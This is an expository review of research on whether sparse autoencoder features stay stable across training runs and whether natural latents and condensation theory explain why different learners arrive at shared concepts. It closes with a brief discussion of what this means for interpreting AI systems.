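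Some of this agreement may come from the restriction itself. The published code starts each direction at a cluster centre, so if the runs used the same centres, their dictionaries matched before training began. A separate test gives better evidence that the restricted features are meaningful. Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects and checked, for each object, whether a single feature indicated that it was present. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% with TopK to 94% with the restricted dictionary.

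These studies disagree about which ordinary design is more stable. Song and colleagues rank TopK above ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose report the opposite, as do Fel and colleagues, who found a similarity of 0.71 for ReLU and 0.54 for TopK. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active features, which lowered their average. The studies also use different measures, which makes their results harder to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures side by side, including the average similarity to the closest counterpart and Paulo and Belrose's strict test. Comparison would be easier if other studies did the same.

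### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed picture so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%.

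| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Share in at least 95% of runs | Share in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

JumpReLU activates a feature only above a threshold learned for that feature. ReLU was again more stable than TopK but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Within TopK, allowing more active features improved the reconstruction and reduced stability. This makes sense if sparsity selects one description from many equivalent ones, because a weaker sparsity constraint rules out fewer of them.

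Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features, the ones that kept reappearing, damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. They removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings.

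Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the directions that best summarised them in one run summarised the unstable features of other runs almost as well. The unstable features covered a region with roughly 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space, so some overlap would occur by chance. Still, the close match suggests that the dictionaries often learned different directions within the same region, much as Alice and Bob chose different axes for the same two abilities.

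Features can vary between training runs when many of them share a low-dimensional space, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data. They created 100 features and confined 20 of them to a two-dimensional plane. Dictionaries nearly always recovered the other 80, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

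More training makes features more stable only up to a point. In one experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the one trained on all 500 million, but only 2% of the features passed a strict matching test. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct almost equally well with mostly different features.

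Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as both amounts grow. However, the proof assumes that all the best dictionaries contain the same features and that training finds one of these dictionaries. The experiments with different seeds call these assumptions into question.

### Is it the dictionary or the network?

When two variational autoencoders learn different latents, the generative models themselves differ. But in each sparse autoencoder comparison, all the dictionaries describe the same activations from the same network. If two dictionaries for Llama share only 30% of their features, the descriptions of Llama differ, but this doesn't show that two separately trained copies of Llama would.

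At least some features are more than artefacts of the dictionary. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. Automatic descriptions of the random network's features could still score well, so a plausible description is weak evidence that a feature is real. Reappearance in many runs is better evidence because it depended on what the network had learned.

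Researchers can compare features across two networks by correlating the features' strengths on the same inputs. They can't match feature directions by angle, because each network has its own activation space. They should also train several dictionaries for each network, using different random seeds, because the agreement between dictionaries for the same network provides a baseline. Suppose two dictionaries for network A share 42% of their features, and so do two for network B. If a dictionary for A shares 38% with one for B, most of the mismatch probably comes from variation in dictionary training. If it shares only 5%, the networks probably differ too.

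*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares features from different language models. Ghosh and colleagues summarise its finding as similarity between the spaces the features span, which is weaker than a match between individual features. A shared seed can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that the dictionaries in one public collection, which covers different layers of the Gemma 2 models, all used the same seed. They suspect this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

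For some purposes, it matters more whether two features have the same effect than whether they point in the same direction. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares effects by removing a feature in one dictionary and its partner in another, then measuring how the network's output changes. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found an average similarity of only about 0.35 between dictionaries for the same network, but its measure of how localised causal effects are was stable across separately trained networks. Some conclusions about a network can therefore hold across dictionaries with different features.

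### Scoring dictionaries by condensation

Matching treats each feature separately, whereas condensation scores the features as a set and also takes into account which observables each feature is about. The article *elementary condensation* tests this score on small transformers and GPT-2. It records a network's last-token activations on 50,000 short passages, then extracts features with a sparse autoencoder, with principal component analysis and, as a control, with random directions.

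The author turned each feature into a yes-or-no latent that was "on" for the passages where the feature was strongest. The latent's scope was the set of token positions it shared information with. He kept the most informative features and also stored each token separately so that nothing was lost. He then calculated how many bits the features saved compared with storing the tokens alone. He repeated this with different thresholds for "on" and used the best result for each method.

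The first test used artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no concepts. One concerned all eight tokens in a sequence, two each concerned half of the tokens, and four each concerned a neighbouring pair. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the improvement that the true concepts would give, well ahead of the other methods. Its best threshold made each feature active 15% of the time, the true frequency of the concepts.

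The next test used the first eight words of simple children's stories from the TinyStories dataset. The sparse autoencoder again came first and principal component analysis second, though by smaller margins. The sparse autoencoder's top feature detected the opening "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about nearly every position. The top principal component mainly indicated whether the last word was a function word, such as "the" or "to".

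The order reversed in the experiment with prompts that repeat a word from a pool of 50, where principal component analysis came out ahead. Identifying that word takes $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits. The sparse autoencoder's four single-word features were all inactive on 92% of prompts and together conveyed only about 0.56 bits, while the four coarser principal components could convey up to 2.9 bits. With a pool of eight words, four single-word features would convey 2 bits, and the lead of principal component analysis shrank. Sparse autoencoders suit concepts that are rare and either present or absent, unlike a choice among 50 words.

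As expected, no method found useful shared concepts in three further tests. One used random passages from the web, where a given position has no consistent role. That result depends on treating token positions as the observables, so it doesn't show that ordinary text lacks shared concepts. The pipeline involved about a dozen choices, and although the ranking of the methods stayed the same under the changes tested, the exact scores are less reliable.

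None of this tests the objectivity theorem, because a good score for one dictionary doesn't show that another good dictionary would agree with it. The proposed two-seed test would take the top concepts from each sparse autoencoder and check whether their bundles agree as closely as the approximate theorem requires. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet. Gerasimov and colleagues found stable subspaces, which are a similar kind of agreement between groups of features, but they didn't group the features by scope.

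The test would have to include enough features. Suppose Alice's and Bob's dictionaries each have a feature for every word in the pool of 50, but the researcher keeps only four from each, with no overlap. Knowing Bob's four features then leaves 0.55 of the 0.56 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, so the dictionaries seem almost completely different. If the researcher kept all 50 features, each dictionary's features would determine the other's exactly.

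## What the agreement rests on: the world, the questions or a shared upbringing

Two learners may arrive at the same latents for different reasons. In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, a talk on latent variable models, Eisenstat (2026) asks what about the world and our representations lets the concepts of people and neural networks correspond. The answer determines which other learners would share those concepts.

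One possibility is that the world alone determines the latent, so any capable learner would arrive at it whatever questions it had to answer. The temperature of a gas is a good candidate, because almost any way of examining the gas seems to lead to it.

Agreement may instead depend on the questions learners ask. Botanists call a tomato a fruit because they ask which part of the plant holds the seeds, while cooks treat it as a vegetable because they ask what it goes well with. Two botanists who had never met would agree, and so would two cooks. This kind of agreement is intersubjective, meaning it holds between observers who share a point of view, even if theirs isn't the only correct one.

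Learners may also agree only because they had the same upbringing. Two people who learned the Greek constellations will both pick out Leo, but its stars lie at very different distances from Earth and have no special connection. Someone from another tradition may group the same stars differently.

Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Suppose two networks trained on the same photographs both have a latent for dogs. If a network with a very different design learns from the same photographs and has no such latent, the agreement probably came from the shared design. If it does have one, researchers can change the task, or divide the photographs into different observables. If the latent still appears, it probably comes from the photographs. But people choose what to photograph, so a final test would use data that nobody had selected. Comparing runs with different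 seeds is the weakest test, because the runs share almost everything else.

### The argument for shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem and Eisenstat's both support an argument with four premises:

1. The learners assign the same probabilities to the data.
2. They divide the data into the same observables.
3. Their latents are of the required kind.
4. Latents of that kind exist for those observables.

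It follows that one learner's latents determine the other's. The theorems prove this last step, so any doubts must be about the premises. For example, real learners make the same predictions only approximately, and the million-bit channel shows that even small differences can matter.

The theory of natural latents requires Alice's latents to be natural and Bob's only to mediate, while condensation requires both learners to have good scores. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates condensation's requirement with 36 points on a plane. The points fall into four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. A model with latents for the cluster centres, the group centres and the common shape scores well on most questions, because a single point gives a fairly good idea of where its cluster's centre is.

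Gillen and Chiang compare this with two models that are closer to what engineers usually build. The first generates each point from all the previous ones, so a question about only the last point requires reading the information behind every point. The second turns a single random vector into all 36 points, so a question about any point requires reading the whole vector. Either model could predict the data perfectly and still fail the third premise. The second model's inner layers might contain something like the cluster centres, but the theorem would then apply to those, not to the random vector.

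Gillen and Chiang consider a concept more objective if we would expect agents with different implementation details to use it. This standard rules out a shared upbringing as the source of agreement, but not shared questions, since both agents start from the same 36 observables.

The fourth premise may not hold, as the examples of the rainy mornings and the seasons showed. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat looks for conditions loose enough for interesting data to meet, but strict enough that any two models meeting them must nearly agree. We don't yet know how much of the world meets such conditions.

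### Eisenstat and Wentworth on objectivity

In *Condensation*, Demski reports that the founders of the two theories differ philosophically. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests there is a universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming this.

Wentworth starts from the physical system instead of the observer. Chaos soon erases every detail of a gas except a few quantities such as its energy, so those quantities are all that any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent, could use to predict the gas a little later.

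Demski adds that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this leaning, because it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from relabelling. That result holds once the givens are fixed, but the theorem doesn't determine them. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't establish the stronger view by itself either, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on two observables. Both theorems therefore prove intersubjective agreement. Anything stronger would require showing that the world also determines how to divide it into observables.

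### Different observables, different latents

Eisenstat avoids the term "observable variables". As Demski explains, dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and some of the variables may be concepts the learner has already formed. Demski prefers to interpret the given variables as questions of interest. Two learners must mean the same thing by the questions, even if they don't know the answers.

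The questions also determine what counts as relevant. In a good condensation, someone can answer a typical question by looking in only a few places. A telephone directory allows this for people who want a particular person's number, but not for people who have a number and want to know whose it is, although both have the same information.

A toy language with four equally likely sentences shows how much the choice of observables can matter:

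| Sentence | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Subject | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | cat | sleeps | none | the cat | sleeps |
| The cats sleep | cats | sleep | none | the cats | sleep |
| The old cat sleeps | old | cat | sleeps | the old cat | sleeps |
| The old cats sleep | old | cats | sleep | the old cats | sleep |

Alice divides each sentence into a subject and a verb. Grammatical number is a natural latent because either phrase shows whether the sentence is singular or plural, and once we know that, the verb gives no further information about the subject. Alice gets a perfect condensation by filing number under both phrases and the presence of "old" under the subject alone.

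Bob divides the same sentences by word position. The first word is always "the", so he can ignore it. Each of the other positions shows whether the sentence contains "old". Position 3, for instance, has a noun if it does and a verb if it doesn't. But position 2 doesn't show number when the word there is "old", and position 4 doesn't when it is empty. Bob's perfect condensation therefore has one latent for the presence of "old", which covers all three positions, and two latents for number. One of these covers positions 2 and 3 and is blank when the sentence contains "old", and the other covers positions 3 and 4 and is blank when it doesn't.

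Alice and Bob make identical predictions, and both store two bits. The objectivity theorem implies that anyone with a perfect condensation of the phrases must share Alice's widest latent, and anyone with a perfect condensation of the positions must share Bob's. But Alice's widest latent, the number, gives no information about Bob's, which is whether the sentence contains "old". Bob can work out the number from his three latents together, but he has no single latent for it.

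Alice's choice of observables isn't neutral either. She needs some grammar to divide a sentence into a subject and a verb, so she has already used one linguistic concept to find another.

For real text, *elementary condensation* suggests that phrases and clauses might work better than token positions, which yielded no useful shared concepts in random passages from the web. Using phrases could also make the search manageable. Fifty positions have about a quadrillion possible scopes, while repeatedly splitting fifty words into two parts gives only 99 units, including the single words. The paper does not test this idea.

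### Latents that survive regrouping

With pictures, too, the concepts a learner forms may depend on the questions it has to answer. In the example of two red squares from *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, the concept of a square is useful only for questions about many pixels. A learner that only had to answer questions about single pixels would have little reason to form it.

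Some latents depend less on how the learner divides the data. Suppose a video shows a ball that is red or blue with equal probability. In each of ten frames, the ball appears at random on the left or right of a screen two pixels wide. If the observables are the frames, colour is a natural latent because every frame shows it. The ball's position in one frame gives no information about the other frames.

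If the observables are the two pixels instead, each pixel's history shows where the ball was in every frame, because the pixel is dark whenever the ball is on the other side. The pixels therefore share all ten positions. They also share the colour, except in the 0.2% of videos where the ball stays on one side throughout. The colour is thus shared, at least approximately, under both divisions, while the positions are shared only under this one.

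This suggests testing whether a latent comes from the world by dividing the data in many ways and checking whether the parts still share it. Temperature does well on this test, because any two large enough chunks of a gas share it, such as the left and right halves. But some divisions hide it. For example, one observable could be the positions of all the molecules in an ideal gas, and the other their velocities. In a sealed box without gravity, the positions carry no information about the velocities, so the two observables don't share the temperature.

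Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observables as separated in space or time, though their theorem doesn't require it. A defender of Wentworth's stronger view could argue that this is the right way to divide the world, since things mostly affect what is near them and every observer occupies a particular place and time. That argument is plausible for gases and balls but less helpful for text, where word positions and phrases both come in sequence yet lead to different latents. Neither theorem covers two learners who start from different observables.

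Another objection to using temperature as a model case is that thermodynamics depends on the observer's choices. To calculate the entropy of a classical gas, physicists divide its possible states into cells of arbitrary size. For a fixed amount of gas, though, changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy and leaves the temperature unchanged. The observer's choice of which differences to track is a more serious difficulty. When two very similar gases mix, an observer who can tell them apart calculates an increase in entropy, while one who cannot distinguish them calculates none. Both correctly predict the measurements available to them, so this is again intersubjective agreement.

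### The explanation from shared data

The agreement that researchers observe among today's networks may simply reflect training data shaped by people and a shared tendency to reach similar kinds of simple solution. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and vision models mostly from photographs that people chose to take. Ordinary cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see. A network trained on photographs of cars and one trained on sentences about cars both learn what people notice about cars. The networks may therefore be converging on a human view of the world at a human scale. Networks trained only on simulations of quantum systems, or on protein folding, might develop concepts that match those of neither language models nor vision models.

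A network trained on all these kinds of data at once might converge on a single picture of reality, but the data would still come from instruments that people designed to answer their own questions. There is also reason to doubt the network would converge, because physical theories at different scales don't always fit together smoothly. For example, ray optics predicts infinite brightness along the curves where light rays focus. To explain the pattern that appears there, physicists combine ideas from ray and wave optics. A learner that understood both theories might keep two sets of concepts instead of merging them.

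In machine learning, a representation is usually just an internal encoding that helps a model learn and generalise. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that recent claims about convergence, including the Platonic hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, have moved from this engineering sense towards the more demanding idea of a mental representation. If so, similar encodings are not enough to show that two networks represent the same reality.

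The explanation from shared data fits the evidence well, since nearly all the comparisons of language and vision models used data that people had produced or selected. But the world may still play a part. People write about cars as separate objects partly because the parts of a car move together, whoever is watching. The theory of natural latents also allows for different concepts at different scales, because it ties each latent to particular observables. For example, temperature can be natural for chunks of gas even if it is useless for describing a protein. The argument is therefore stronger against a single universal set of concepts than against agreement between learners given the same questions.

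### What babies and networks show

Wentworth and Lorell argue for convergence partly on the grounds that babies learn words from a handful of examples. As a rough calculation, suppose a baby learns from each example only whether one object falls under the word. Five examples then provide at most five bits, enough to choose between 32 possible meanings. But there are more than $10^{300}$ ways to choose a group from a thousand objects, so the baby must have ruled out nearly all of those groups before it hears the word.

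This is strong evidence that people don't get most of their basic categories from language, but the categories could still come from evolution rather than from the world.

Evolution can't directly explain why neural networks also seem to contain structure that people can interpret, since networks don't share our history. The evidence from babies and networks together looks stronger than either alone, because they have neither training sets nor human brains in common.

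Even so, people and networks could share categories because of a single cause. Evolution may have given people certain categories, which shaped their writing and photographs, and networks may have learned the categories from those. Researchers could test this by training networks on recordings that nobody had framed or selected, made with sensors unlike the human senses. If a network trained only on ultrasonic echoes still had separate latents for trees and animals, a shared upbringing would be a much less convincing explanation.

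### Reading an AI system's concepts

The source of the agreement matters to anyone who hopes to understand an AI system by finding human concepts inside it. If the world forces the agreement, methods that work on today's models should also work on very different ones. If the agreement depends on shared questions, those methods should work on systems that model the same things people do. If it comes mainly from human data, it could weaken when developers change how they train their systems, for instance by letting them learn from their own experiments. A safety plan that relies on human-readable concepts is much less secure in this last case.

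Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents, and use words to refer to those latents. A person and an AI system could do this without similar training if both met the theorem's conditions for those parts.

Demski suggests two ways to apply condensation. Researchers could treat a network's activations as the givens and condense them into features that are easier to interpret, or they could design new models that organise information as a condensation does. He considers both promising but doubts that condensation is a general theory of interpretability, partly because it doesn't account for the amount of computation required.

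Using activations as the givens also limits what the objectivity theorem can show. It would imply that two researchers who condense the same network's activations well enough will find matching bundles of features, but not that a person has the corresponding concepts or that another network, whose activations are different givens, has the same features. To compare a network with a person, researchers would need givens that both model, such as the words of a text.

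They would also have to decide what it means for a feature to be about certain words. *elementary condensation* compares two methods on a small transformer trained on three words that share a topic. The first method looks for words that share information with the topic feature and finds all three. The second deletes the feature and checks which predictions get worse. It finds only the second and third words, because the network predicts the first word before it has any evidence about the topic.

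Only the first method links the topic to all three words, so it gets the better condensation score. But the author argues that researchers should use the first method to study the structure of the data and the second to study how the network behaves.
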